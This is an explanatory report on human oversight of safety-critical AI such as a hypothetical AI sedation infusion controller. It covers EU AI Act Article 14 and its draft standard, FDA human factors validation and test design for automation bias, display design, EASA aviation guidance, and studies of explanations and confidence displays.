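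That classification may not hold if the utility comes to trust the predictions, cancels its routine inspections and sells the standby pump, because a failing bearing that the system missed could then cut off a hospital's water. Chlorine dosing raises the reverse problem. An independent alarm that shuts off a bad dose makes a failure of the AI much less dangerous, but the definition does not settle whether a provider may count such safeguards. A cautious provider would assume that it may not, since otherwise it could avoid the high-risk rules by pointing to an alarm that its customers ought to have. The definition also covers danger to property, but the exception to the exclusion mentions only health and safety, so an optimiser whose failure would wreck a turbine in an empty building is hard to classify.

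The European Parliament presented the change as targeted. According to its summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), AI functions that only assist users or optimise performance are exempt from the high-risk duties if their failure poses no health or safety risk. The old wording already referred to dangerous failures, so both waterworks systems would probably have received the same classification under it. For systems that can hurt people, the new definition seems to clarify the old one more than it narrows it.

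### New dates and a long tail of exempt systems

The AI Act's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2027 for the products in Annex I. The Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, on the grounds that standards and national authorities were late. Parliament adopted the text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), it was published in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and entered into force three days later.

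A system already on the market before its compliance date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption applies to the type and model, so a maker that lawfully sells one infusion controller in July 2028 can go on selling identical ones for years without meeting Article 14, although medical-device law continues to apply. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed, but it is unclear from the provision whether a public hospital counts as a public authority.

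The rule could also discourage improvements. A maker that redesigns a confusing stop screen in 2029 may have to meet all the high-risk requirements if an authority considers the redesign significant, so some makers may leave the screen as it is.

### The draft European standard on oversight

Article 14 sets no numbers partly because EU product law leaves technical detail to harmonised standards. Once the EU cites a harmonised standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the matching legal requirement. The standard for Article 14 is to be prEN 18229-3 ("pr" marks a draft). BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* gives its scope as terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. It is primarily for organisations in any sector that place AI systems on the market or put them into service.

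The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) lists several topics that Article 14 does not address. The risk management subsections cover the reaction timeframe, the technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention, "overload and conflict", and the review of oversight assignments. All of these issues arise with the infusion controller. The nurse has limited time before a wrong rate does harm, and she has two other patients. The headings do not show how strict the clauses are, which could set a hard limit on an overseer's workload or only require that the workload be documented.

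The draft sorts oversight measures into three categories: retrospective review, alert-triggered intervention and continuous monitoring. A doctor who reads the night's log at 8 a.m. is doing retrospective review, and the other two are forms of supervision. No category heading refers to approval in advance.

Another part covers measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, with subsections on the conditions for doing so and on "limitations on residual risk". Article 14 lets a provider meet its duty partly by giving the hospital instructions, so without some limit, a provider could respond to a dangerous flaw by telling nurses to watch for it.

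The draft covers automation bias in two subsections, one on awareness and one on testing. The functions it lists for the overseer (disregard, override, reverse and safe state transition) closely follow the wording of Article 14.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026, with a German public enquiry until 7 October 2026, and comments still have to be resolved. Human oversight only recently got a separate standard. In February 2026, it was still part of prEN 18229-1, together with logging and transparency, according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC)'s *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). ETUC also reported that a related draft on quality management, prEN 18286, failed to get enough votes at its enquiry and received 1,288 comments. A similar result for the oversight standard would leave providers little time before December 2027.

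*Human factors in the age of AI* (Vatn and Myklebust, 2026), published in a newsletter for safety engineers, describes the shortage of standards on human factors and AI as an unresolved gap. It notes that the next edition of IEC 61508 refers explicitly to AI and cybersecurity but treats human factors only briefly and mostly by implication. Vatn and Myklebust wrote it in May, before prEN 18229-3 appeared as a separate draft. That draft may fill part of the gap for the AI Act, though not for functional safety.

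### Guidance from Spain and from ISO/IEC

ISO and IEC have their own project, ISO/IEC 42105, which gives guidance on human control and monitoring of AI systems. It was at ballot until 19 February 2026, according to ETUC, and DIN's *Information technology* (2025) lists it as a draft international standard. It is unclear whether a final edition has followed. ISO/IEC 42105 is titled as guidance, whereas prEN 18229-3 is meant to contain requirements, so a hospital would find the guidance more useful for planning staff and procedures than for proving that a manufacturer has broken a rule.

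AESIA's guideline is more concrete and more debatable than either. It dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus, and AESIA plans to update it. For high-risk uses, it generally recommends a "human in the loop", meaning that a person validates every action before it happens, however many there are. Its example is an insulin pump for which a doctor checks each proposed dose.

This is sensible for a system that proposes a few doses a day. But for the infusion controller, the nurse's 432 approvals would take 7.2 hours of her twelve-hour shift, at one minute each. Real automated insulin pumps also adjust the dose every few minutes, too often for a doctor to approve each change.

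AESIA's alternative is a "human on the loop", which it defines as intervention after the event and does not particularly recommend for high-risk systems. Many engineers use the phrase to mean real-time supervision. AESIA's definitions barely cover that job, although it is the one the nurse does and two of the three categories in prEN 18229-3 describe versions of it.

AESIA also recommends that every system have a mechanism for immediate deactivation and a continuity plan to restore the process it supports. Article 14 is a better guide here because it requires the system to halt in a safe state. If a continuity plan takes ten minutes to restore sedation, a patient could wake up after five with a tube in the throat. AESIA's recommendation to record both the system's proposal and what the person finally did is easier to accept, because the record would show whether a nurse ever disagrees with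 the controller.

### Can a duty of oversight make things worse?

The policy researcher Ben Green thinks that rules like these can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and argued that they share two flaws. First, the evidence suggests that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect of them. Second, the policies therefore legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can adopt a bad tool, cite the official who signs off its outputs as a safeguard, and blame that official when something goes wrong.

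Green studied government decisions about people, but the argument also applies fairly easily to machinery and drugs. A hospital might justify buying a controller that is wrong too often by saying that "a nurse is always in charge". If a patient is then hurt, the hospital has a log to prove that the nurse had a stop button and did not press it.

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review that justification and decide whether to approve it.

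Sterz, Baum, Biewer and colleagues offer what amounts to a reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024). They treat the reduction of risk as the main purpose of oversight and hold that it can be effective, provided the overseer meets four conditions:

- causal power: she can actually change what the system does and what follows from it;
- epistemic access: she can find out what she needs to know about the situation;
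- self-control: she is able to decide and to act on her own decision;
- fitting intentions: she means to do what the role is for.

The nurse at 3 a.m. has causal power over the pump beside her, but much less over the one across the room. Her epistemic access is poor if the pump shows the dose in small grey digits. Ten hours into a shift, fatigue weakens her self-control. Her intentions are probably fine, unless the ward rewards her for clearing alarms quickly.

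Article 14 covers causal power and epistemic access quite well, since overseers must be able to override and stop the system, understand its limits and interpret its output. It covers little of self-control beyond awareness of automation bias, and the rest depends on whether the hospital provides the "necessary support" under Article 26. Neither article deals with intentions, although the training and authority that Article 26 requires could help.

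The views of Green and of Sterz and colleagues are closer than they first appear. Sterz and colleagues' four conditions describe when oversight works, and Green gives evidence that in practice it often doesn't. Someone who accepts both should conclude that an overseer who fails to meet any one of the conditions is no safeguard, and that a provider should not be allowed to count her as one.

Part of Green's objection has less force against the AI Act than against a policy that relies on oversight alone. The Act also requires providers to meet requirements on accuracy, robustness and risk management, and oversight is aimed particularly at the remaining risks. But Article 14 does not expressly require evidence that overseers catch errors in practice. Requiring that evidence is the part of Green's proposal most worth adopting, and a demanding clause on testing for automation bias in prEN 18229-3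 could supply some of it.

### The United States

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 14, and the rules depend on the sector. The Food and Drug Administration regulates AI in medical devices, but a 2016 statute exempts some decision-support software if, among other conditions, clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The Federal Aviation Administration's rules for large aircraft require cockpit systems that let the crew intervene in a way suited to the task and manage their own errors. Car makers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. CISA's AI guidance for industrial plants and utilities is not legally binding. This approach can fit each sector's hazards closely, but an AI system that no regulator clearly covers may face no oversight requirement. The EU also leaves cars and aircraft to sector rules, so the contrast with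 Europe is smaller there.

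## How is safe use designed and tested before release?

Regulators expect medical device makers to show that people can use a device safely, so makers have to produce some evidence that overseers catch errors, even though Article 14 of the AI Act does not expressly require it. The makers' main reference is IEC 62366-1, the international standard on usability engineering for medical devices. It covers usability only where it affects safety, so a screen that nurses find annoying but can use safely is largely outside its scope.

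The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has its own guidance on the subject. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, explains that the FDA's guidance describes specific activities and methods, whereas IEC 62366-1 describes the process. A maker that sells in both markets can run one programme for both.

### From a use specification to a list of dangerous scenarios

The process starts with a use specification, which describes the users, the patients, the place and the purpose. For the infusion controller, the users might be intensive-care nurses, some in their first week, who each look after three sedated adults, wear gloves and work at night in dim light. If the maker wrote only "trained clinicians in a hospital", every later test would be easier to pass.

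Next, the maker identifies the features of the user interface that affect safety and the use errors each could cause. One such feature is the field for the patient's weight. In a hypothetical example from the FDA, American users enter a weight in pounds into a device that accepts only kilograms. On the infusion controller, the same error would record an 80 kg patient as weighing 176 kg, making a weight-based dose 2.2 times too high. In another of the FDA's examples, a device times out and returns to its previous settings without the user noticing. If the infusion controller did this, a nurse who lowered the rate but turned away before confirming it would leave her patient on the old rate.

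The maker then writes hazard-related use scenarios, which are sequences of tasks and events that could lead to harm. Each has to be concrete enough for people to act out. For example, a patient with liver failure clears the sedative slowly, and the controller, whose training records included few such patients, raises the rate from 4.0 to 8.0. The nurse, who has been turning another patient, comes back after six minutes, reads the new rate and has to recognise that it is too high.

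Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, a presentation by two members of the FDA's human factors team, lay out this analysis as a table with a row for each task. An invented extract for the infusion controller, with some columns left out, might look like this:

| User task | Possible use error | Potential harm | Risk control | Test of the control |
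|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the patient's weight | The nurse types pounds | Overdose, collapse in blood pressure | The controller compares the weight with the patient's record | Nurses enter weights from charts in both units |
| Supervise the rate | The nurse leaves a wrong rate in place | Overdose, collapse in blood pressure | Fixed ceiling on the rate; the screen marks large changes | The controller doubles one patient's rate during a simulated shift |
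| Take over when the controller drops out | The nurse does not notice that the adjustments have stopped | The patient wakes with the tube in place | The pump holds the last rate and sounds an alarm | The tester cuts the data connection |

The FDA defines a critical task as one that could cause serious harm if the user performs it incorrectly or not at all. Omissions are important for AI because a nurse supervising a system can fail by doing nothing, and under this definition that failure belongs in the analysis.

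IEC 62366-1 lets the manufacturer test either all hazard-related scenarios or a subset chosen mainly by severity of harm. Severity is a sensible criterion because a doctor can say what a doubled dose would do, but nobody can reliably estimate how often nurses will make a particular mistake on a device that does not exist yet. Selecting by severity also keeps rare but dangerous scenarios in the test.

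### Formative tests and the summative test

Formative tests are run while the design can still change. According to the FDA, they can use simple mock-ups, and participants can think aloud as they work. The infusion maker might show printed screens to five nurses and ask each for the current dose. If a third of all nurses would misread the small grey digits, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the five will. The designer can then enlarge the digits and test again with a working prototype.

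The FDA ranks risk controls in much the same order as IEC 61508, with design changes first. It counts automating a task that people often get wrong as a design change. For example, if an AI controller sets the infusion rate, a nurse can't type 40 instead of 4.0. But the nurse now has to notice when the controller sets the wrong rate, which is a new source of use error that the maker has to test.

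The summative test, which the FDA calls human factors validation, examines the finished interface. Participants who represent the real users perform every critical task, with the final instructions and the training customers would receive. They are not allowed to think aloud, because nurses don't do that when working on a ward. The maker's employees cannot take part, except in rare cases. Some time must pass between training and testing, because people forget what they learn. The FDA accepts an hour's break for some devices and recommends a day or more for others. It also wants distractions in the test room where they could affect use, so the infusion test needs dim light, other alarms and two more simulated patients.

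Observers record use errors and "close calls", in which a participant makes a dangerous mistake but recovers in time, and interview the participants afterwards. The FDA wants makers to time only tasks they have defined in advance as time-critical, such as correcting an overdose.

When a maker finds a serious problem, the FDA accepts more training or a clearer manual as a remedy only with new data showing that it works. The FDA does not accept a plan to fix a correctable flaw in the next version. Some risk may remain if the maker shows that it can't practicably be reduced further and that the benefits outweigh it.

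### What the FDA asks for in 2026

These validation rules come from the 2016 text of the FDA's human factors guidance. The current edition, *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2026), dates from August. According to Research Collective, a human factors consultancy, the update added new definitions, shortened the section on documentation and removed a sample report. Expectations for validation testing did not fundamentally change, according to Emergo by UL's *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026). Because this is guidance, a maker may use another method if it can justify doing so.

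A companion guidance, final since May 2026 and in effect since 1 August, covers how much of this work a maker sends to the FDA. Fiala and Maiorana describe three categories, from a short summary to a full report with validation data. In one example, the maker of an implantable infusion pump has to submit a new validation test when it replaces the monochrome screen of the doctor's programming device with a colour touchscreen. In another, a company needs only the summary, with no new human factors test data, when it changes the algorithm of software that detects gut lesions but leaves the interface, users, training and labelling unchanged.

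The second example is reasonable if the question is whether people can still read and operate the screen, but it is harder to accept for AI that a person has to supervise. Suppose an update cuts the infusion controller's errors from four a shift to one a week. The screen is identical, but a nurse who rarely sees an error may stop looking for one, and the remaining errors may be harder to recognise. The FDA's flowchart has no step for how often users will meet a wrong output. A maker that printed the new accuracy figure in its instructions would change the labelling and so leave the lowest category, but it might still avoid a new test by arguing that no critical task was affected.

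The FDA issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025 and has made finalising it a priority for fiscal year 2027, according to Taylor (2026) in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*. In the draft, the FDA warns that users may be unable to verify an AI's recommendation themselves, even with full information about the model. It expects users to misinterpret model outputs more often when they have little training in reading them, have to act urgently or work with a model that changes through updates. All of these conditions could apply to the nurse. Where a maker relies on information to control a risk, the FDA wants evidence that users can find that information and apply it in real clinical decisions.

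Henry and Forton (2026), in *FDA's Human Factors Expectations for AI-enabled Software Functions*, add that the draft's risk analysis should cover both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. They write that a maker might in some cases have to compare people who use the AI with people who use a similar device without it. This comparison goes well beyond an ordinary usability test, which has no comparison group.

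A guide by Mathias and colleagues in the journal *NEJM AI* identifies seven risks in how people use AI devices, including automation bias, loss of skill and confusion between operating modes. Existing approval requirements cover many such risks only partially, according to *Guidance for safer AI-enabled medical devices* (2026), a summary by TU Dresden, the lead researchers' university. The team still has to pilot its recommendations, so it is not yet clear how much they would improve a test.

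### What fifteen participants can show

In the 2016 text, the FDA sets a general minimum of 15 participants for each distinct user group. The infusion maker might need 15 nurses, 15 doctors who choose the target level of sedation and 15 technicians who install the software.

If a problem affects a share p of users, the chance that at least one of n participants runs into it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 15 participants, a problem that affects 10% of users has a 79% chance of appearing (1 − 0.9¹⁵).

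| Share of users affected | Chance that 15 participants reveal it | Participants needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79% | 29 |
| 5% | 54% | 59 |
| 1% | 14% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 2,995 |

A test with no errors also does not rule out a substantial error rate. By the same reasoning as for the 59 nurses in the intervenability test, the 95% upper bound on the error rate after 15 error-free sessions is about 18%, the value of p for which (1 − p)¹⁵ = 0.05.

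The FDA bases its minimum partly on a 2003 experiment by Faulkner, in which 60 people used a piece of software. Random groups of 15 found an average of 97% of the known problems, and every group found at least 90%. But a problem that affects 1% of users has only a 45% chance of appearing in a study of 60 people, so the known problems probably left out many that were this rare.

The FDA treats validation as a mainly qualitative test, meant to find which part of an interface causes trouble and why, rather than to measure error rates. It also points out that formulas like the one above unrealistically assume that every user has the same fixed chance of trouble. This is a fair defence of using small tests to find design faults. In another of the FDA's hypothetical examples, three participants start to purge an infusion line while it is still connected to the patient, and two others say that the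 screen confused them. The maker redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the second test. If each test had 15 participants and the redesign left the error rate at 3 in 15, the probability of seeing no errors in the second test would be only 3.5% (0.8¹⁵).

Small tests are much less useful for finding rare, severe errors. Suppose nurses make a tenfold typing error once in 2,000 manual rate changes. If 15 nurses each enter ten rates in a test, the chance of seeing at least one such error is about 7%. With 5,000 controllers in service and two manual changes a day on each, nurses would make an average of five such errors a day.

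The maker can partly avoid this problem by creating the dangerous situation instead of waiting for it. The tester types 40 and checks whether the pump flags the entry, or makes the controller double a rate and checks whether the nurse notices. Such a test shows how often people and safeguards fail once the situation has arisen. It doesn't measure how often the situation arises, which has to be estimated from tests of the model on patient records and from experience in service. If the model is wrong in 1% of decisions and nurses miss 30% of the wrong rates, about 0.3% of all decisions will be wrong and uncorrected. That estimate is unreliable if either figure is, and it leaves out any scenario that nobody thought of.

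### Wrong, uncertain and missing outputs

Usability tests of an AI controller have to include outputs that are wrong, uncertain or missing. If the controller is always right, a nurse who accepts every output gets a perfect score. A test of a conventional pump, by contrast, can reveal a great deal even if the pump works perfectly throughout.

Wrong outputs should vary in how easy they are to spot. Many nurses will notice a rate that doubles at once, but fewer will notice one that rises by 3% every five minutes and doubles in two hours. The tester also checks whether the nurse responds differently to uncertain outputs, such as a rate that the controller marks as low confidence. If she doesn't, the label is not working as a safeguard.

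Tests of what happens when the AI gives no output should use difficult cases. In its draft on AI-enabled devices, the FDA explains that some models have a quality check that discards poor inputs, and that the discarded cases may be the hard ones. If the infusion controller stops adjusting the rate when its signals look strange, the nurse may have to take over for her most unstable patient, so a test that simulated the dropout with a stable patient would be too easy.

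The frequency of errors matters as much as their type. If a third of the rates in a session are wrong, the nurse soon learns to check every one, and the test overstates how well nurses would catch errors in real use. A two-hour session with three patients has 72 rates, so one wrong rate is 1.4% of the total, close to the 1% in the original example. It should come late, after perhaps 60 correct ones, when the nurse has had time to start trusting the controller.

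A realistic test, though, provides only one good observation per nurse. Once she has caught the controller in an error, her response to a second error will mostly show how well she watches a machine she already distrusts.

### A test for automation bias

To find out whether the controller makes nurses miss things, the maker needs a comparison group that works without it. In a hypothetical trial, the maker randomly assigns 124 nurses to two equal groups. One group supervises the controller, and the other sets the same pumps by hand. Both groups work for two hours with the same simulated patients, readings and interruptions. The nurses know that equipment may malfunction, but not when or how.

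After about 100 minutes, a brain-activity sensor on one patient works loose. Its reading suggests the patient is waking up, although the patient is lying still and their blood pressure is falling. The controller doubles the rate. In the other group, each nurse sees the same misleading reading and decides for herself what to do.

The main result is the share of patients on a dangerous rate ten minutes later. Suppose it is 30% with the controller and 10% without. The loose sensor alone accounts for the 10%, and working with the controller accounts for the other 20 percentage points. Without the control group, the maker could blame all 30% on the sensor. A test with 62 nurses in each group has about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size at the usual 5% significance level, while a test with 15 in each group would probably miss it.

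Several other measurements help to explain the result:

- whether the nurse looked at the blood pressure or the patient before she left the rate alone, which an eye tracker or an observer can record;
- the time from the wrong rate to her first look at it, and from there to her correction;
- how many correct rates she overrode;
- how confident she was, and what she thought was happening, according to an interview afterwards.

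A nurse who leaves a wrong rate unchanged may not have looked at the blood pressure, or she may have looked but trusted the controller over the evidence or misunderstood the evidence. Each of these problems calls for a different change to the design. Testers also need to count how often nurses override correct rates, because a nurse who rejected every rate would catch every error but lose the benefit of the controller.

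The maker should also record how long each patient spends outside the target sedation level over the whole session, because the controller may keep patients steadier than nurses can by hand for 100 minutes and then do worse in the last 20. A controller can cause automation bias and still harm fewer patients overall, so regulators need this record as well as the count of missed errors.

### From the test room to the ward

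Nurses in simulations expect trouble, so laboratory tests tend to overstate their vigilance. A control group doesn't solve this, because both groups may be unusually alert, and the measured difference between them may be smaller than it would be in real use. The FDA warns that participants in formative tests can be unrealistically careful, and that participants in clinical studies usually receive different training and supervision from real users.

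Under the FDA's rules on validation results, if interviews show that unrealistic test conditions caused an error, the maker may classify the error as a "test artifact" and discount it. There is no matching procedure for successes, though these can be artifacts too, as when a nurse catches a wrong rate only because being in a test makes her more alert.

In-situ simulation makes testing more realistic. The tester puts a manikin in a real bed on the ward and runs the scenario during a night shift, with the usual lighting, noise and staff. This can reveal problems that a test room would not, such as a curtain that hides the pump from the next bed or a corner where the wireless connection fails. However, the nurse still knows that the manikin is not a patient, and the ward needs an extra nurse for the real patients, so staffing is better than normal during the test.

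The maker can answer some questions only by studying real use. The FDA wants simulated testing first, and a study of an unapproved device on patients may need its formal permission. A staged release can then limit the number of people at risk. In a first "shadow" stage, the controller calculates rates that nobody sees while nurses keep setting the pumps by hand. With 20 beds, it would calculate 172,800 rates in 30 days, so an error that occurs once in 10,000 calculations should appear about 17 times. This stage provides good evidence about the model but can't show how well nurses would supervise it, because they don't see the rates it calculates.

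The next stage might be live use on 50 beds for 90 days, with extra staff. If 1% of the rates are wrong, there will be nearly 13,000 wrong ones, and reviewers can check a sample to see how often nurses stepped in. But if a dangerous overdose begins only once in ten years at each bed, the expected number in the whole pilot is about 1.2, and there is a 29% chance of none. A pilot with no such overdoses is therefore weak evidence about the worst accidents, and the organisation has to keep looking for them after full release.

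The FDA is considering a similar sequence for devices that use generative AI. Its August 2026 discussion paper describes evidence ranging from tests on past patient data, through shadow deployment, to prospective studies where warranted, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, as National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) stresses, and comments are due by 19 October 2026. The same order would suit the infusion controller, although it is not generative AI. Before each stage, the maker and the hospital should agree on the results that would stop the release, because withdrawing the controller is much harder once a ward has reduced its night staff.

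## What must an operator be able to see and understand?

Whether the nurse notices a wrong rate in time depends heavily on what the controller's screen shows her. Designers often analyse what she needs using the concept of situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divided into three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next.

Suppose a patient's blood pressure has dropped and the controller has just raised the sedative rate to 8.0. A nurse who reads both figures has perceived the situation but may not realise that the sedative is causing the drop. Even if she does, she may expect the rate to stay at 8.0 when the controller is about to raise it again. Larger digits would help a nurse who has not seen the rate, but they would not correct either of these misunderstandings.

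| Level | What the nurse needs to know | What the screen could show |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the AI is doing | The current rate and the last change, in digits she can read from the next bed |
| Understanding | Why | The readings that led to the change |
| Understanding | How reliable this output is likely to be | A mark when a signal is poor or the patient is unlike those in the training records |
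| Anticipation | What the AI will do next | The next planned rate, and the minutes until it applies |
| Anticipation | Whether the AI is near its limits | How close the rate is to the fixed ceiling, and whether the controller is about to drop out |

Reliability is probably the hardest of these to display. A model can calculate a confidence score, but the same model produces the rate, so both can be wrong for the same reason. The maker therefore has to check that the score is calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the rates with a score of 90% turn out to be acceptable. Even a score that is calibrated across all patients can be far too high for those with liver failure.

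Nuclear regulators ask for much the same information in control rooms, with or without AI. The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) wants an interface to give operators enough unambiguous information, including the status of automated controls, to maintain situation awareness in every operating mode. According to *Human Machine Interface (HMI)* (2025), an ONR guide for inspectors, the interface should also confirm that a safety system has worked and let operators compensate for one that has failed.

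Two of ONR's points apply to the infusion controller. A display that carries safety-critical information should make its own failures visible, because a frozen blood-pressure reading looks the same as a stable one. ONR also considers it good practice to keep the most important indications permanently visible in a fixed place, so that operators can recognise a fault from the pattern of lit and dark panels. Operators lose this advantage if the maker moves the dose into a menu to tidy up the screen.

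### Mode confusion

Mode confusion occurs when an operator is mistaken about which mode an automated system is in and so misinterprets what it shows or does. On 20 January 1992, Air Inter Flight 148, an Airbus A320, hit a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Its autopilot had two descent modes that shared a knob and display window. In one mode, "-3.3" meant a descent angle of 3.3 degrees, or roughly 800 feet a minute at approach speed, while in the other, "-33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet a minute.

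The aircraft descended at about 3,300 feet a minute. French investigators could not establish the cause with certainty, but one likely explanation is that the crew meant to set a descent angle while the autopilot was in vertical-speed mode. Airbus later changed the display to show the vertical speed in four digits.

That autopilot involved no machine learning and apparently did what its settings required, but an AI controller can have the same problem. Suppose the nurse overrides the rate and sets it to 4.0. In one mode the controller keeps her rate until she releases it, and in another it resumes control after thirty minutes. If the screen shows only "4.0" in both modes, she has to remember which applies. Showing "4.0, manual until released" or "4.0, automatic control resumes in 12 min" would remove the ambiguity.

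### Explanations for people with different amounts of time

Developers, investigators and operators need different explanations of why an AI system produced an output. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) therefore distinguishes explanations for developers, for end users during operation, and for governance and maintenance afterwards, according to *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026).

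When a loose sensor makes a sedated patient appear to be waking, the developer, the investigator and the nurse need different information. A developer can spend a week finding out how strongly the model relies on brain activity across 10,000 decisions. An investigator needs a log of the readings, the software version, what the screen showed and what the nurse did to reconstruct the events. The nurse has only a few seconds, so "Rate raised: brain activity up. Blood pressure falling" might be enough to send her to the bedside, whereas a ranked list of forty weighted inputs would mostly delay her.

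Operators also differ in how much time they have, so an explanation that suits one may be useless to another. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* (2025) describes prototypes from the European research project HAIKU. One directs a lone pilot's attention to the relevant instruments after a sudden shock, which typically disrupts thinking for about 20 seconds. Another helps a crew choose a new destination when weather closes an airport. That crew has time to compare runway lengths, fuel and passengers' connections, and to discuss the options with the AI.

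Much of the explanation can happen before the shift starts. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025), a small review of 12 articles, reproduces four questions that a transparent system should let its users ask: why it did one thing and not another, when it succeeds or fails, when they can trust it, and how they can correct its errors. The nurse can learn in training that the controller performs poorly for patients with liver failure, so the screen only has to show her that this patient has it.

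### EASA's guidance and its 2025 proposal

EASA's approach depends on how much authority the AI has. Its May 2023 roadmap has four levels (EASA, 2026). At Level 0, the AI only gathers and analyses information. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes decisions or acts automatically under human oversight, and at Level 3 it does so with little or no real-time human intervention. The infusion controller would be at Level 2.

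EASA divides Level 2, its level for human-AI teaming, into cooperation (2A) and collaboration (2B). A cooperative system carries out tasks towards the user's goal, while a collaborative one can also take the initiative and negotiate. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* places the break with today's cockpit automation between 2A and 2B. A pilot whose AI can take the initiative needs a display that shows what the AI is trying to achieve as well as how far it has got.

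Pilots cannot follow a complex model's calculations no matter how much theory they learn, so the same paper calls for the AI to provide an added layer of explanation.

In March 2024, EASA published the second issue of its AI Concept Paper, non-binding guidance that covers Levels 1 and 2. It treats timing as part of explainability. The information has to be understandable, reliable and relevant, have the right amount of detail, and reach the user when they can act on it.

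EASA's rulemaking began on 10 November 2025 with Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that responds to the AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, a trade-press article, EASA describes operational explainability and human-centred design as key to ensuring operators understand a system's limits and can intervene safely. The proposal initially limits how critical an AI system's function may be, and it bars certified systems from continuing to learn in operation. The ban on learning should help operators as well as engineers, because a pilot's knowledge of the system stays valid until the next controlled update.

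These specifications are general. EASA plans a second proposal to connect them to existing aviation rules. It was due in 2026, according to AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). On 3 June 2026, EASA proposed a third issue of the Concept Paper, with comments due by 12 August. This issue extends the guidance to Level 3, where the human user may be remote or absent, and to further techniques such as reinforcement learning (EASA, 2026). EASA's September list of recent documents contains neither a second proposal nor a final rule.

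The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It told Halldale that humans must remain the sole decision-makers and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation. Read literally, the first demand would rule out Level 2 altogether. EASA says that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and suggests that authorities ask whether the expected human role is realistic in abnormal operations. This test seems more useful, because a pilot with full formal authority may not have time to use it.

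There is little operational experience to settle the dispute. *Development of a Holistic Assessment Framework for the Design of AI-Based Automation* (Stroeve, Kirwan and Everdij, 2026) reports that no AI system with a medium level of automation is yet active in aviation operations. The evidence therefore has to come mainly from simulations and other fields.

### Do explanations and confidence displays improve decisions?

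The experiment closest to the infusion controller found almost no benefit from explanations. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, asked 86 intensive-care doctors to set doses of two drugs for a series of patient cases. The doctors sometimes saw an AI recommendation, with or without a simple explanation of which patient data had mattered most. The recommendations strongly influenced the doses, but adding the explanation did not increase that influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with whether the explanations had influenced their prescriptions, which is a good reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys.

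The doctors looked at cases on a computer, without a patient in front of them, so they might behave differently at the bedside. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI recommendations* (2024), by the same group, tracked the eyes of 19 intensive-care doctors in a hospital simulation suite. The doctors paid more attention to unsafe recommendations than to safe ones, but they gave the explanations no more attention when the recommendation was unsafe, which is when they should examine the reasons. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a modest effect.

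*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger test, in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed the cause of acute respiratory failure in written cases with chest X-rays. Some of the AI models were deliberately biased, and the explanations highlighted the parts of the image that the model had used.

| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from a baseline of 73% |
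|---|---|
| Standard AI | +2.9 percentage points |
| Standard AI with explanations | +4.4 points |
| Biased AI | −11.3 points |
| Biased AI with explanations | −9.1 points |

With the biased AI, the explanations recovered about 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant (95% confidence interval: a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2). The study therefore does not rule out a worthwhile benefit, but it makes it unlikely that such explanations could undo most of the damage from a biased model.

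Confidence displays have helped operators in at least one time-critical task. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports an experiment in which 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator. A neural network helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw its confidence, updated as they flew. The pilots who saw the updates had significantly fewer stalls and were more likely to reverse their first response when it wasn't working. The experiment is old and small, but it tested professionals under time pressure and measured what happened to the aircraft.

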